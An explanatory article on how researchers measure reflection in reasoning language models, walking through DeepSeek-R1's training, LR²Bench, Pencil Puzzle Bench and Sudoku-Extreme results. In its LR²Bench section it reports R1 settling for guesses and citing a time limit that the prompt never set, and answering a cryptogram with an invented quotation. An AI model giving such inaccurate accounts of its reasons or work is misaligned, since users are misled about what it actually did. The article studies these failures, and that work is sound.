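# Reflective reasoning in large language models: how assumption-making, backtracking and self-refinement are measured

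## What reflection means in a reasoning model, and why it is hard to measure

A reasoning model is a large language model trained to write out its working at length, in a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before it gives a final answer. The trace can run to tens of thousands of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). Much of it resembles rough work, with values tried and dropped, sums done twice, and remarks that something has gone wrong. Reflection is any step in which a model examines or revises its own earlier steps. OpenAI and DeepSeek, whose models made the method famous, both credit such steps with much of the gain in mathematics and programming. To test whether reflection produces that gain, researchers since late 2024 have given models puzzles, planted mistakes in their working, removed or suppressed the reflective passages, and trained small models with and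 without examples of changing course.

### How models came to write long traces

Language models wrote out reasoning steps before anyone trained them to reflect. By 2022 researchers knew that simple prompts such as "Let's think step by step" raised scores on multi-step problems, and Simon Willison's *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models* describes o1 as a specialised extension of that trick. Such prompts mostly produced steps that followed one another without branching or returning to earlier ones. *Towards Reasoning Era*, a survey by Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025), treats a trace as a sequence of logical steps and distinguishes short chains of thought from long ones. In a short chain, the number of steps stays under a small bound, each step leads only to the next, and no step occurs twice. A long chain allows far more steps, lets one step branch into several, and lets a later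 step return to an earlier one, which the survey calls reflection.

OpenAI announced o1 on September 12, 2024. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), reinforcement learning taught the model to correct its mistakes and to try a different approach when the current one fails, but OpenAI did not publish the full training method. On the 2024 AIME, a 15-problem exam for strong American high-school students, OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average, while o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each.

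DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, did publish one in January 2025, together with the weights of its model R1. Reinforcement learning makes a model's rewarded outputs more likely, and the paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), describes a very plain reward. The researchers began with an experimental version, R1-Zero. They gave it questions whose answers a program can check, such as a mathematics problem with a definite result or a coding task with test cases, and had it write 16 responses to each. A response earned reward for a correct final answer and, with equal weight, for putting its working between the required markers. Nothing scored the working itself. The algorithm then compared each response with the other attempts at the same question:

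A_i = (r_i − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards)

Here r_i is the reward of response i, and A_i is its "advantage", which determines how much the update raises or lowers that response's probability. Suppose all 16 responses follow the format, four have the right answer, and a right answer is worth one point. The four get an advantage of about +1.73 and the other twelve about −0.58. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. To keep each update small, the method caps how far a response's probability can move and penalizes the model for drifting from a reference copy.

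The reward is a single number for the whole response. If a trace contains a false start that the model later withdraws, and the final answer is right, training makes both the false start and the withdrawal more likely, whether or not they helped.

Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's average score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its responses grew much longer. DeepSeek's researchers attribute the longer responses solely to the model's own adaptation, and they highlight one passage where the model reconsiders as an "aha moment". But they also doubled the maximum response length at step 8,200, and they report that length and accuracy both jumped at that point. For R1 itself, they first fine-tuned the base model, training it further on thousands of chosen examples of readable, conversational reasoning. Some of R1's reflective manner may come from those examples.

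### Four kinds of reflective step, on a small Sudoku

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *LR2Bench*, illustrate reflection with a 4×4 Sudoku. Every row, every column and every 2×2 corner block must hold the digits 1 to 4 once each, and a dot marks a blank:

```
. 3 . 1
. . 4 .
. 2 . .
3 . 1 .
```

They gave the puzzle to QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from the Chinese Qwen team. At one point the model writes in its trace that the top-left cell could be 2 or 4, and it tries 2. This is assumption-making, which means trying a value or hypothesis that the model has not derived, to see what follows. The top row now reads 2, 3, blank, 1, so its third cell must be 4. But the third column already has a 4, one row down. The model finds this conflict through verification, which is checking a result against the conditions it must meet. It then goes back to the top-left cell and changes the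 2 to a 4. This is backtracking, which means abandoning a line of reasoning and returning to an earlier point to try another.

Self-refinement requires a draft. A model might fill the whole grid but write the third row as 1, 2, 4, 3, which puts two 4s in column three and two 3s in column four. If the model notices this without outside correction and swaps the last two digits, it has refined its own answer.

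The puzzle can also be solved by deduction, without guessing. The top row is missing 2 and 4. Its third cell cannot be 4, because there is a 4 below it, so that cell is 2 and the top-left cell is 4. Column three is now missing only a 3, which goes in the third row. Column two is missing 1 and 4. The second row already has a 4, so the 1 goes there and the 4 goes in the bottom row. The bottom row is then missing only a 2. The top-left block is also missing a 2, which leaves a 3 for the second row. The third row then has a 1 at the start and a 4 at the end. The completed rows are 4321, 2143, 1234 and 3412.

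Both routes depend on the 4 in column three and end in identical grids. One solver supposes a 2 and then finds that it conflicts with the 4, while another looks at the 4 first and never writes the supposition down.

### Words, revisions and effects

Studies of reflection measure rather different things. The easiest method is to count words. DeepSeek's researchers had three people draw up a list of ten reflective words, among them "wait", "mistake", "verify", "however" and "but", and found that the count rose five- to sevenfold during R1-Zero's training. A raw count also rises when the traces get longer. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) uses a narrower list and marks a response as reflective if it contains any term on the list. In DeepSeek-R1's output, "wait" made up about 97.2% of the hits, so for that model the measure depends almost entirely on that one word. *Decoupled Physical Modeling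 and Execution for Physics Reasoning* (2026) still looks for phrases such as "hold on" and "let me check".

Other researchers look for the act of revising, which means that someone, usually another language model, has to read and label the trace. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) counts backtracking only where a trace explicitly drops an approach after detecting an error, and verification where it systematically checks an intermediate result. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (Feng, Kempe and colleagues, 2025) uses a broader category, "review", for any stretch that checks, restates, deletes or rewinds earlier material without advancing the solution. The second study's labelling model agreed with human annotators 90% of the time. A stretch that merely restates an earlier line would count as review but not as backtracking,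 so rates from the two studies are not comparable.

Measuring whether reflection affects the answer is a separate problem, and it requires an intervention or at least a comparison. In *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), Essential AI gave models a question along with working that led to a wrong answer, and recorded whether they still reached the right one. It called the reflection explicit if the output pointed out the mistake, and implicit if the answer was right but the output never mentioned a mistake. By this definition, a model that ignored the bad working and solved the problem afresh would also count as reflecting implicitly, though it is debatable whether it reflected on anything.

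The Essential AI experiment also shows why it matters who starts the reflection. A reasoning model reflects spontaneously when it stops halfway through a trace to recheck a sum. A user can also ask for a check, as in early work on prompted self-correction, and Essential AI's researchers did something similar by adding the word "Wait," after the faulty working. In one case, a partly trained model was asked which input makes a short program produce a given output, and it repeated the output. After "Wait," it wrote that it thought its answer was wrong, and corrected it. But the added word hints that something may be wrong, and a model working alone gets no such hint. Chen and colleagues built their puzzle benchmark because most earlier evaluations tested how well models use explicit feedback, which doesn't show whether they go through the whole process of reflection unprompted.

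Whether a model reflects may also depend on whose reasoning it is examining. Essential AI tested 40 partly trained models on six datasets, giving 240 combinations. At least one instance of reflection appeared in 231 of them when the faulty reasoning came from another source, and in 154 when it was the model's own. The comparison is uneven, so this gap is weak evidence that models have a blind spot for their own mistakes. For GSM8K, a set of school word problems, there were 9,070 items with outside reasoning and at most 140 with a model's own, so models had far more chances to reflect at least once on outside reasoning. The set with models' own reasoning also contained only questions that every tested model of the same size had already failed.

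### Four obstacles

As the Sudoku shows, a correct answer does not reveal how a model reached it. A score on hard puzzles is evidence of reflection only to the extent that the puzzles require it, which is difficult to guarantee. The physics study compared a base model with a version fine-tuned to set out the physical system before calculating. Both found the correct speed of 4.43 metres per second in a problem about two buckets hung over a pulley, although the base model used reflective phrases substantially more often across a larger sample. Wrong answers are no more informative, because a model may catch four slips and miss a fifth, and a marking scheme based only on the result records a failure.

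Words like "wait" are also an unreliable sign of revision. They can introduce a change of plan or a check that confirms what the model already had. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) reports that what models write after reaching an answer is mostly shallow self-monitoring and rarely leads to a substantive revision. A model may also reject an attempt without saying so. Gandhi and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to hit a target. Midway through training, its traces contained remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high". Later the remarks disappeared, and the model wrote one attempt after another until one was correct. It was presumably still rejecting failed attempts, but a keyword search would have recorded a decline in reflection.

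Models also reflect more when a problem is going badly, much as sicker people see more doctors, so reflection can be associated with wrong answers even when it helps. Suppose a model gets 15 of 16 attempts right on an easy question, with review taking up a tenth of each trace on average, and 4 of 16 right on a hard one, with review taking up four tenths. Pooling the attempts would make review look harmful, even if the traces with more review did better on each question. To avoid this, Feng and colleagues collected 16 traces per question from each of ten models and compared traces only with others for the same question. For most models, a larger share of review still went with lower accuracy, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed the opposite on mathematics.

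Comparing sixteen attempts at the same question improves on pooled figures because it holds the question's difficulty fixed. But the attempts can diverge from the first line, and an early mistake gives the model more to go back over. To control for how badly an attempt was already going, researchers have to change the trace themselves and see how the answer changes.

The last obstacle is access to the raw reasoning trace. When OpenAI launched o1, it showed users a model-written summary instead. Its reasons included user experience, competitive advantage and keeping open the option of monitoring an unaltered chain of thought. Showing summaries has since become standard among the leading closed developers. OpenAI's current guide for programmers, which covers GPT-6.2 Astra, describes how to get optional summaries and the number of reasoning tokens used, but the reasoning text is not available.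 Anthropic's *Thinking*, the equivalent guide to the Claude models, states that no setting returns the raw chain of thought. Newer models such as Claude Fable 5.2 return no thinking text by default, and when a user asks for a summary, a different model writes it. Google also provides only summaries for the Gemini 2.5 and 3 series, according to its guide *Gemini thinking*.

An outside researcher can therefore measure how long a closed model reasons, but cannot count its false starts, since a summary may leave them out, or edit a sentence of the trace and let the model continue from there. Such work depends mostly on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Eight of the ten models in Feng and colleagues' study were open-weight, and the other two, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok 3 mini, were closed models whose traces researchers could read at the time. OpenAI also has an open-weight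 family, gpt-oss. In *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, it tells companies that host these models to return the raw trace by default, which OpenAI's own hosted models do not do. Open models are often smaller than the leading closed ones and some months behind them, so a finding about how DeepSeek-R1 or a Qwen model backtracks may not carry over to GPT-6.2 Astra.

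## LR²Bench: puzzles meant to require assumptions and backtracking

Anyone can score a model's final answer, even if its developer hides the reasoning trace. Researchers can therefore compare closed and open models on reflection by using problems that a model could hardly solve without it. In LR²Bench, Chen and colleagues collected 850 puzzles for this purpose and tested 16 models on them. DeepSeek-R1 and o1-preview, an early version of o1, did best. Newer models have long since overtaken both, so the scores no longer show how well the best models do.

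### The six kinds of puzzle

All the puzzles are constraint satisfaction problems, in which the solver assigns values to variables so that every stated rule holds.

| Puzzle | Number and source | What the solver does |
|---|---|---|
| Crossword | 150 from the *Los Angeles Times* and *Vulture*, in 5×5, 10×10 and 15×15 grids | Finds words that fit the clues and agree where they cross |
| Acrostic | 100 from Printable Puzzles | Answers word clues whose letters, moved to numbered places, spell a quotation |
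| Logic puzzle | 200 from Printable Puzzles, with four items in each of four to seven categories | Works out from the clues which items belong together |
| Cryptogram | 100 from Printable Puzzles | Decodes a quotation in which each letter stands for another |
| Sudoku | 200 from 1sudoku, half of them 4×4 and half 9×9 | Fills the grid without repeating a digit in any row, column or block |
| Drop quote | 50 that the researchers made from common quotations, 50 from Printable Puzzles | Puts each column's letters in the right rows to spell a quotation |

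Chen and colleagues argue that these puzzles require the full range of reflective steps. A crossword clue may have several good answers, and only the crossing words show which is right. The solver has to try one and may have to drop it later, as in the 4×4 Sudoku.

LR²Bench was meant to test whether models make assumptions and backtrack spontaneously, but its prompts give them a good deal of help. Each prompt contains two worked examples and a list of guidelines. The Sudoku guidelines tell the model to try a number when no choice is obvious, and to backtrack if that leads to a contradiction. The cryptogram guidelines recommend trying another assumption when one doesn't work. All six prompts also ask for a response without "redundant and repeating content", which might discourage a model from checking its work.

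### Four ways to score a puzzle

Each puzzle has many parts, or subtasks, such as the words of a crossword or the cells of a Sudoku. Suppose there are N puzzles, and a model gets c_i of the n_i parts of puzzle i right. The expression 1(…) equals 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 if it does not. The four scores are then:

```
Completion ratio     CR     = (number of complete responses) / N
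Subtask accuracy     S-Acc  = (1/N) × Σ (c_i / n_i)
Exact match          EM     = (1/N) × Σ 1(c_i = n_i)
50% partial match    PM-0.5 = (1/N) × Σ 1(c_i / n_i ≥ 0.5)
```

A Sudoku with nine of its ten blanks filled correctly scores 0.9 on subtask accuracy, 1 on partial match and 0 on exact match. Incomplete responses apparently count as wrong, since no model's subtask accuracy on any task exceeds its completion ratio. This would lower the scores of models that often fail to finish. QwQ-32B-Preview, an early Qwen reasoning model, completed 66% of the easy 4×4 Sudokus and got 60% of the full set exactly right, or about nine in ten of those it finished.

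### The results

The table gives exact-match scores, in percent, for two leading reasoning models, the smaller o1-mini, and the conventional model GPT-4o. The averages weight each kind of puzzle equally.

| Puzzle | o1-preview | DeepSeek-R1 | o1-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossword | 24.7 | 16.7 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Acrostic | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Logic puzzle | 41.0 | 42.5 | 23.5 | 3.5 |
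| Cryptogram | 13.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Sudoku | 50.0 | 50.0 | 27.0 | 14.5 |
| Drop quote | 13.0 | 7.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Average exact match | 23.6 | 20.0 | 9.1 | 3.2 |
| Average subtask accuracy | 58.7 | 58.4 | 41.3 | 43.7 |

R1 and o1-preview each scored 50% on Sudoku by solving all 100 of the 4×4 grids and none of the 9×9 grids. On crosswords, o1-preview solved 74% of the 5×5 grids and R1 solved half of them, but no model solved a larger one. The decline is more gradual on logic puzzles. As the number of categories rises from four to seven, o1-preview's score falls from 92% to 48%, 14% and 10%, while R1's falls from 90% to 36% and 16%, then rises to 28%. o1-preview solved 245 of the 850 puzzles overall, and 183 of the 245 were 4×4 Sudokus, 5×5 crosswords or four-category logic puzzles.

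### How small errors add up

The averages seem to tell a simple story: reasoning models get well over half of the parts right but can rarely put a whole solution together. It is tempting to put the difference down to poor reflection, since a model that checked its work would presumably find the few wrong parts. But a large gap between the two scores can arise from ordinary errors. If a puzzle has n parts and a model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others, then it gets the whole puzzle right with probability

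P(all parts right) = pⁿ

If a model gets each part of a puzzle right 90% of the time, independently of the others, its chance of solving a 20-part puzzle is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. The score is low because the model has 20 chances to make an error, not because it has a special deficit in reflection. To solve half of these puzzles, it would need to get 96.6% of the parts right.

Real errors aren't independent, and the exact-match score depends heavily on how they cluster. A model with 90% subtask accuracy would score zero on exact match if it got two parts wrong in every 20-part puzzle, but 90% if it solved nine puzzles in ten perfectly and got every part of the tenth wrong.

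If all the 5×5 crosswords have ten answers, like the two that Chen and colleagues print, a model's word accuracy gives a rough estimate of how many grids it would solve if its errors were independent. GPT-4o got 73.2% of the words right, which predicts that it would solve about 4% of the grids, and it solved 4%. R1 got 87.2% of the words right, which predicts 25%, but it solved 50%. For o1-preview the prediction is about 60%, and it solved 74%. One would expect these extra solutions from models that use crossing letters to correct their guesses, because a word that fits all its crossings helps to make the neighbouring words right.

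Some clustering of errors happens without any reflection, though. On the easy 4×4 Sudokus, GPT-4o got 68% of the cells right and solved 26% of the grids. If errors in the ten blanks were independent, it would have solved about 2%. A misplaced digit usually displaces another, so errors tend to come in groups.

*LongCoT*, a 2026 benchmark, is designed to make difficulty accumulate. Its 2,500 problems consist of interdependent steps that leading models can manage individually, so failures come from the length of the whole problem. Even there, a low score could mean that a model makes mistakes more often or that it catches a smaller share of them.

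### How the models failed

Chen and colleagues also read failed responses. Their example of a model that doesn't reflect is GPT-4o's attempt at a puzzle about four commuters, each with an anniversary, a means of transport and a famous cousin. GPT-4o went through the clues once, drew a few conclusions and filled in the rest with little justification. A final check would have caught an error in its answer, which gave the rider of the 10-speed bike the date March 6 although one clue allows only January 28 or November 23.

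However, the puzzle does not require backtracking. Two of the clues show that Malia is Liam Neeson's cousin and rides a mountain bike. Malia and the 10-speed rider have the first and last dates, in some order, so the segway and skateboard riders have the middle dates, March 6 and November 2. Morgan Freeman's cousin has one of the middle dates and doesn't ride the segway, so must ride the skateboard. Robert Duvall's cousin has a later date than the segway rider, so the segway rider must be Tom Cruise's cousin. Cruise's cousin comes after the skateboarder, so the skateboarder has the earlier middle date. The rest can be deduced in the same way, without guessing.

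QwQ-32B made assumptions and backtracked on this puzzle, but it rejected the correct date for Bradley's anniversary. It first tried March 6 and found a contradiction, then tried November 2, the correct date, and found another. The second contradiction arose because the model had apparently concluded earlier that Kayla might ride the 10-speed bike, which is actually Asher's. After rejecting both dates, it gave the best answer it could.

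Other models got stuck when they reached a contradiction. In a puzzle about four runners, Llama-3.1-70B, a conventional model from Meta, ruled out every possible finishing time for a runner called Cassidy, so one of its earlier conclusions had to be wrong. It repeated the same few sentences about Cassidy's times and never went back to look for the mistake.

Loops like this can continue until the model reaches its length limit. Chen and colleagues measured how often sequences of ten words or tokens recurred in each model's responses. They excluded Sudoku because working through it cell by cell is naturally repetitive. Models with more repetition completed fewer responses. QwQ-32B-Preview was an exception: it repeated little but left many responses unfinished because it kept trying new possibilities without reaching a conclusion.

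The third kind of failure was giving up. Chen and colleagues read 50 cryptogram responses from each of two models. QwQ-32B ran out of its 32,000-token context in 15 of them and gave up with a partial answer in 26. R1 settled for its most likely guess in 39 of 50, with limited time as the stated reason. The prompt mentions no time limit, and R1 completed all its cryptogram responses, at an average of about 10,300 tokens, so no limit seems to have forced it to stop.

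R1 failed one puzzle whose plaintext is a quotation from Baudelaire beginning "It is regrettable that". While working, R1 compared word lengths and found that "corruption" was one letter too short for the third word. It then answered with an invented line beginning "The beautiful is the shadow", which fails the same length check because its first word has three letters instead of two.

### How much backtracking do the puzzles need?

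Published logic puzzles can often be solved by deduction alone. In *Solving Logic Grid Puzzles with an Algorithm that Imitates Human Behavior*, Escamocher and O'Sullivan (2019) describe a program that fills in a grid using fixed rules of inference and has no step for guessing. It solved all 68 puzzles they could express in its input format, including the Zebra puzzle, probably the best known of its kind. Their puzzles came from a different website than LR²Bench's, and most had only three items in each category, so some of the 200 puzzles in LR²Bench may well need a guess, but it isn't safe to assume that all of them do.

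Chen and colleagues estimate difficulty by the number of possible solutions, which doesn't measure backtracking, and some of their estimates are wrong. For an easy drop quote puzzle with 15 columns of up to three letters each, they multiply 15 by 3! to get 90. But each column can be arranged independently, so the upper bound should be (3!)¹⁵, or about 470 billion.

Lin, Le Bras and colleagues (2025) measured the need for backtracking more directly in *ZebraLogic*. They generated 1,000 logic puzzles, ran each one 32 times through Z3, a general-purpose logic solver, and counted conflicts, the points where Z3 meets a contradiction and has to back up. Puzzles with no conflicts can typically be solved by working forward from the clues. On puzzles with fewer than 20 conflicts, o1-preview wrote about 400 hidden reasoning tokens per conflict, and the total number of tokens levelled off above 30 conflicts.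 This is better evidence than a score alone that the model spends its extra tokens on search. It is still indirect, because larger puzzles tend to have more conflicts and also need more deduction, and a different solver might avoid some of the conflicts.

Scores on the two benchmarks also differ widely for puzzles with similar numbers of possible arrangements. R1 solved 95.7% of the ZebraLogic puzzles with between a thousand and a million arrangements, but only 36% of the LR²Bench logic puzzles with five categories, which have 4!⁴, or 331,776. ZebraLogic's clues follow a few simple templates, such as one item being directly left of another. Many LR²Bench clues are more complicated, linking two people to two dates but leaving open which person goes with which date. Much of the difficulty may therefore lie in reading the clues correctly.

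### Knowledge and length

Crosswords and acrostics have word clues, so a model also needs to know the answers. GPT-4o got 74% of the words right in the 10×10 crosswords and 56% in the acrostics, while o1-mini got 49% and 35%, even though o1-mini is a reasoning model and writes far more. o1-mini probably did worse because it is a smaller model and knows less. Chen and colleagues conclude that a model needs both knowledge and reflection to score well on exact match, so a low score on these puzzles doesn't show which of the two is missing. Knowledge can also replace search, since a model that recognises a famous quotation from a few letters has little left to decode.

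Length limits affect reasoning models more than conventional ones, and they can reverse a ranking. In *From Natural Language to Exact Cover*, Skaisgiris, Pammer and colleagues (2026) tested versions of the small open model Qwen3-4B on the ZebraLogic puzzles with at most 4,096 tokens of output. The ordinary instruction-trained version solved 66.1% and the reasoning version 27.5%. The reasoning version solved 79% of the smallest puzzles, 8% of the next size and none of the larger ones, probably because it reached the token limit before it could answer. LR²Bench allowed longer outputs, but o1-preview still failed to complete 17% of the 9×9 Sudokus.

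### The case for reflection

Chen and colleagues base their argument mainly on logic puzzles and Sudoku, where outside knowledge hardly matters and the rules are easy to check. On these tasks, o1-preview beat GPT-4o by 37.5 and 35.5 percentage points. QwQ-32B-Preview beat Qwen2.5-72B, a conventional model from the same family with more than twice as many parameters, by 19.5 and 26 points.

The Qwen results fit their explanation particularly well. QwQ-32B-Preview got slightly fewer crossword words right than the conventional Qwen model of the same size (30.2% against 34.6%), but it solved far more logic puzzles (19.5% against 0%) and Sudokus (31.5% against 3.5%). A general improvement would be unlikely to produce that pattern. The reasoning training helped where a solver can test each step against the rules, but not where it has to recall facts such as who directed a television series.

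Such training adds more than reflection. On logic puzzles GPT-4o wrote 953 tokens on average and o1-preview wrote 9,449. The extra tokens could be used for backtracking, but also for carrying a straightforward deduction through to the end, which GPT-4o never did with the commuters. Repeated attempts can also raise scores. Lin and colleagues found that GPT-4o's score on their puzzles rose from 31.7% to 69.1% when it made 128 attempts at each one and they counted a puzzle as solved if any attempt was right. This method is impractical because it relies on knowing the answer, but it shows that a model can often reach a correct grid without a long trace.

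Separating these explanations would require counting how often a model abandoned an assumption and how often it was right to do so. OpenAI hides o1-preview's traces, so this can't be done for that model. R1 and QwQ show their traces, but Chen and colleagues report no such count, and they acknowledge that the length and complexity of the responses limited them to a few typical behaviours. Another option is to test the steps separately. *FineReason* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) does this by having models judge whether a partly solved puzzle can still lead to a solution, and choose the next move.

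The LR²Bench team set up a public leaderboard where developers could submit answers for automatic scoring. In October 2025, its results folder held files for only the original 16 models, and the leaderboard application had stopped with a runtime error. Scores for later models come from other puzzle sets, such as Pencil Puzzle Bench.

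## Pencil Puzzle Bench: newer models on puzzles whose every move can be checked

LR²Bench scored finished answers, so a wrong grid didn't show which step had failed. *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (Waugh, 2026), a newer benchmark, uses a rules engine that can check the board after every move. Waugh picked 300 puzzles from a collection of 62,231 and gave them to 51 models from 11 developers. Waugh's company, Approximate Labs, released the benchmark on March 2, 2026, and announced it in *Pencil Puzzle Benchmark* (2026).

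People solve pencil puzzles, such as Sudoku, by marking a grid. The benchmark's 300 puzzles cover 20 kinds, with 15 of each, from short to long. In Norinori, the solver shades cells so that each shaded cell touches exactly one other shaded cell and every outlined region contains two. In Slitherlink, the solver draws a single closed loop along the edges of the cells, and a number in a cell gives how many of its edges the loop uses. A solver program confirmed that every puzzle has exactly one solution. The puzzles come from puzz.link, a Japanese community whose members share puzzles but consider it rude to post answers, so models are unlikely to have memorised the solutions.

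### What the checker can detect

A model enters its solution as a series of clicks at grid coordinates, much as a person would on the website. After any click, the engine can test the board against the puzzle's rules. It tests local rules first, such as a ban on adjacent shaded cells, and then rules about the whole board, such as a requirement that the loop be connected. When it finds a violation, it returns the broken rule and the cells involved.

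The engine checks the board against the rules, not the solution, so a board that needs backtracking can pass. In the 4×4 Sudoku that QwQ-32B-Preview worked on, the top-left cell should hold a 4. The model's first guess, 2, is wrong but legal, because no other 2 is in that row, column or block. The engine would report an error only when the model later put a 4 in the third cell of the top row, above another 4. The message would identify the two 4s, and the model would still have to trace the mistake back to the 2.

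### One answer without feedback

In the direct setting, the model gets the rules, a solved example and the puzzle, and replies once with a complete list of moves. It gets no feedback, so it can check its moves only in its own reasoning. GPT-4o solved none of the 300 puzzles, o1 solved two (0.7%) and o3 solved nine (3.0%). At medium reasoning effort, GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 solved 6.0%, 7.7% and 9.3%. The best results were 27.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking, 27.0% for GPT-5.2 at its highest effort and 20.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

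Some failures may be clerical, because a model that works out the right grid but miscounts a column when writing out the clicks gets no credit.

Difficulty varies widely between kinds of puzzle. The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026), a newsletter, lists the best direct score on each kind, including 93.3% on Norinori, 33.3% on Slitherlink and 20.0% (three of 15 puzzles) on Sudoku. On three of the 20 kinds, no model solved any puzzle in a single answer.

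Waugh also ran GPT-5.2 at five levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it answers:

| Reasoning effort | Solved | Wrong answer | No response |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 299 | 0 |
| Low | 7 | 293 | 0 |
| Medium | 28 | 272 | 0 |
| High | 62 | 235 | 3 |
| Extra high | 81 | 87 | 132 |

Waugh calls this an 81-fold improvement, but the model solved only one puzzle without reasoning, and if it had solved two, the improvement would have been about 40-fold. The rise from 7 to 81 is more reliable evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 improved similarly, solving one puzzle without extended thinking and 82 with it, at roughly 60 times the cost per attempt.

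At extra-high effort, wrong answers fell sharply, largely because 132 of the 300 requests never returned an answer. (Waugh's text gives the failure rate as 35%, but 132 of 300 is 44%.) These requests all failed after one to four hours, which suggests a time limit on the server. Of the 168 answers returned, 81 (48%) were right. That rate probably overstates the model's ability, since the puzzles that timed out were presumably harder. The official score of 27% counts every timeout as a failure to solve the puzzle.

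As with the longer responses in LR²Bench, some of the extra reasoning may be plain deduction. The reasoning traces of GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6 are hidden, so we can't tell how much of it went into abandoned attempts. Open-weight models did much worse. The best Chinese one, Kimi K2.5, solved 18 puzzles.

The number of moves in a puzzle explains only about 9% of the variation in solve rates, while the kind of puzzle explains 24%. Waugh's best single predictor, at 39%, is how far a standard compression program can shrink the list of moves, a rough measure of how repetitive the solution is. The weak effect of move count suggests that long puzzles are not hard mainly because they offer more chances to slip. Errors may still accumulate, though, because a move is not the same as a step of reasoning. One deduction may settle ten cells, while a single cell may take a long search.

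### Solving with a checker

In the agentic setting, the model works on a live board over many turns, with tools for making moves, checking the board, starting over and giving up. The engine checks the board only when the model requests it. If the model stops before the puzzle is complete, the program prompts it to continue, and the instructions allow it to reset the board and try again. The median attempt took 29 turns and 17 minutes, and the longest lasted 14.3 hours.

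GPT-5.2 at extra-high effort solved 56.0% of its puzzles in the agentic setting. This is not comparable to its direct score of 27.0%, which came from a different set of puzzles. Most models attempted only 30 agentic puzzles, of four kinds, and the top three attempted 84. On the same 84 puzzles, GPT-5.2 rose from 20.2% in the direct setting to 56.0% in the agentic one, while Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking rose only from 28.6% to 33.3%. Without extended thinking, Opus 4.6 solved none of the 30 puzzles in the direct setting and nine in the agentic one.

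Technical failures complicate even these matched comparisons. They ended 29 of GPT-5.2's 84 agentic runs and 33 of Opus 4.6's, all counted as unsolved. The apparent time limit had also lowered GPT-5.2's direct score. An agentic run divides the work among many shorter requests, so part of the gain of nearly 36 points may come from avoiding timeouts rather than from feedback.

### Who found the mistake?

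A model that deletes a wrong digit from a Sudoku may have noticed the clash itself, or it may have asked for a check and been told where the clash was. The success rate doesn't distinguish between these cases, but only the first is self-refinement, since the second relies on outside correction. Some cases fall in between, because a model shows some caution of its own when it asks for a check at a sensible moment, or when it starts over from a board that is stuck but breaks no rule.

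Models can also fail to use feedback. GPT-4o, o1 and GPT-5.2 without reasoning had the same tools as the other models but solved none of the 30 puzzles. GPT-4o's attempts cost an average of $55.57 each. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only one, which involved fitting four-cell pieces into regions. According to Approximate Labs, the solution took 214 tool calls and 62 resets, which looks more like persistence than skill at tracing an error to its source.

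The agentic setting also lets a model do far more work. For Opus 4.6 without extended thinking, an attempt cost about five cents in the direct setting and $10.89 in the agentic one. Separating the effect of the checker from that of the extra work would require a third setting with the same board and number of turns but no checker, which Waugh did not test.

Anyone can replay the recorded runs move by move, so a researcher could count how often a model took back a wrong move before any check had flagged a problem, and how often it did so only afterwards. These counts would measure reflection directly, which a solve rate cannot do.

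### Newer models on Sudoku-Extreme

The most recent models with published results on hard puzzles in these studies are Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. In *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026), Davis, Haller and colleagues tested them in October 2026 for comparison with a small specialised solver. One test was Sudoku-Extreme, a collection of very hard 9×9 grids. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025), which introduced the collection, reported that leading chain-of-thought models solved none of the grids.

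Davis and colleagues also used Snowflake Sudoku, a variant played on joined hexagons with the digits 1 to 6, and Maze-Hard, where the task is to find a shortest path through a 30×30 maze. Each model attempted 50 puzzles of each type, with high reasoning effort and limits of 100,000 output tokens and one hour per puzzle.

| | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku-Extreme, solved | 54% | 68% | 44% |
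| Average output tokens | 50,794 | 28,336 | 18,797 |
| Snowflake Sudoku, solved | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| Average output tokens | 3,797 | 2,303 | 2,447 |
| Maze-Hard, solved | 26% | 26% | 12% |
| Average output tokens | 14,319 | 11,906 | 11,457 |

With 50 puzzles, the margin of error on Astra's 68% is about 13 points either way, so its lead over Opus 5.5 could be due to chance.

In April 2026, Davis and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek V4-Pro and GPT-5.4 on 200 puzzles of each type, and all three scored zero on every type. Models have clearly improved since, but probably by less than these figures suggest. The April models solved none of the Snowflake puzzles from an earlier generator, some of which had extra digits filled in, while the October models solved nearly all of a harder set. GPT-5.2 had also solved a few ordinary Sudokus in Waugh's test. Something in the April set-up,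 such as a tight limit on output, may have held the models back, but the paper gives the limits only for October.

Many of the October failures on Sudoku-Extreme were unfinished attempts. Opus 5.5 reached the token limit on 14 puzzles, and provider errors ended six of Astra's attempts and 11 of Sol's. Most of the wrong grids the models returned broke a row, column or block rule: 12 from Sol, four from Astra and three from Opus 5.5.

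Those grids are the most informative failures for a study of reflection, because a simple final check would have revealed the errors. Sol returned a grid with a repeated digit on about one puzzle in four, though it may have detected the problem. The prompt asked only for a completed grid, so a model that was stuck had no approved way to report it. R1 had likewise submitted best guesses on many of LR²Bench's cryptograms.

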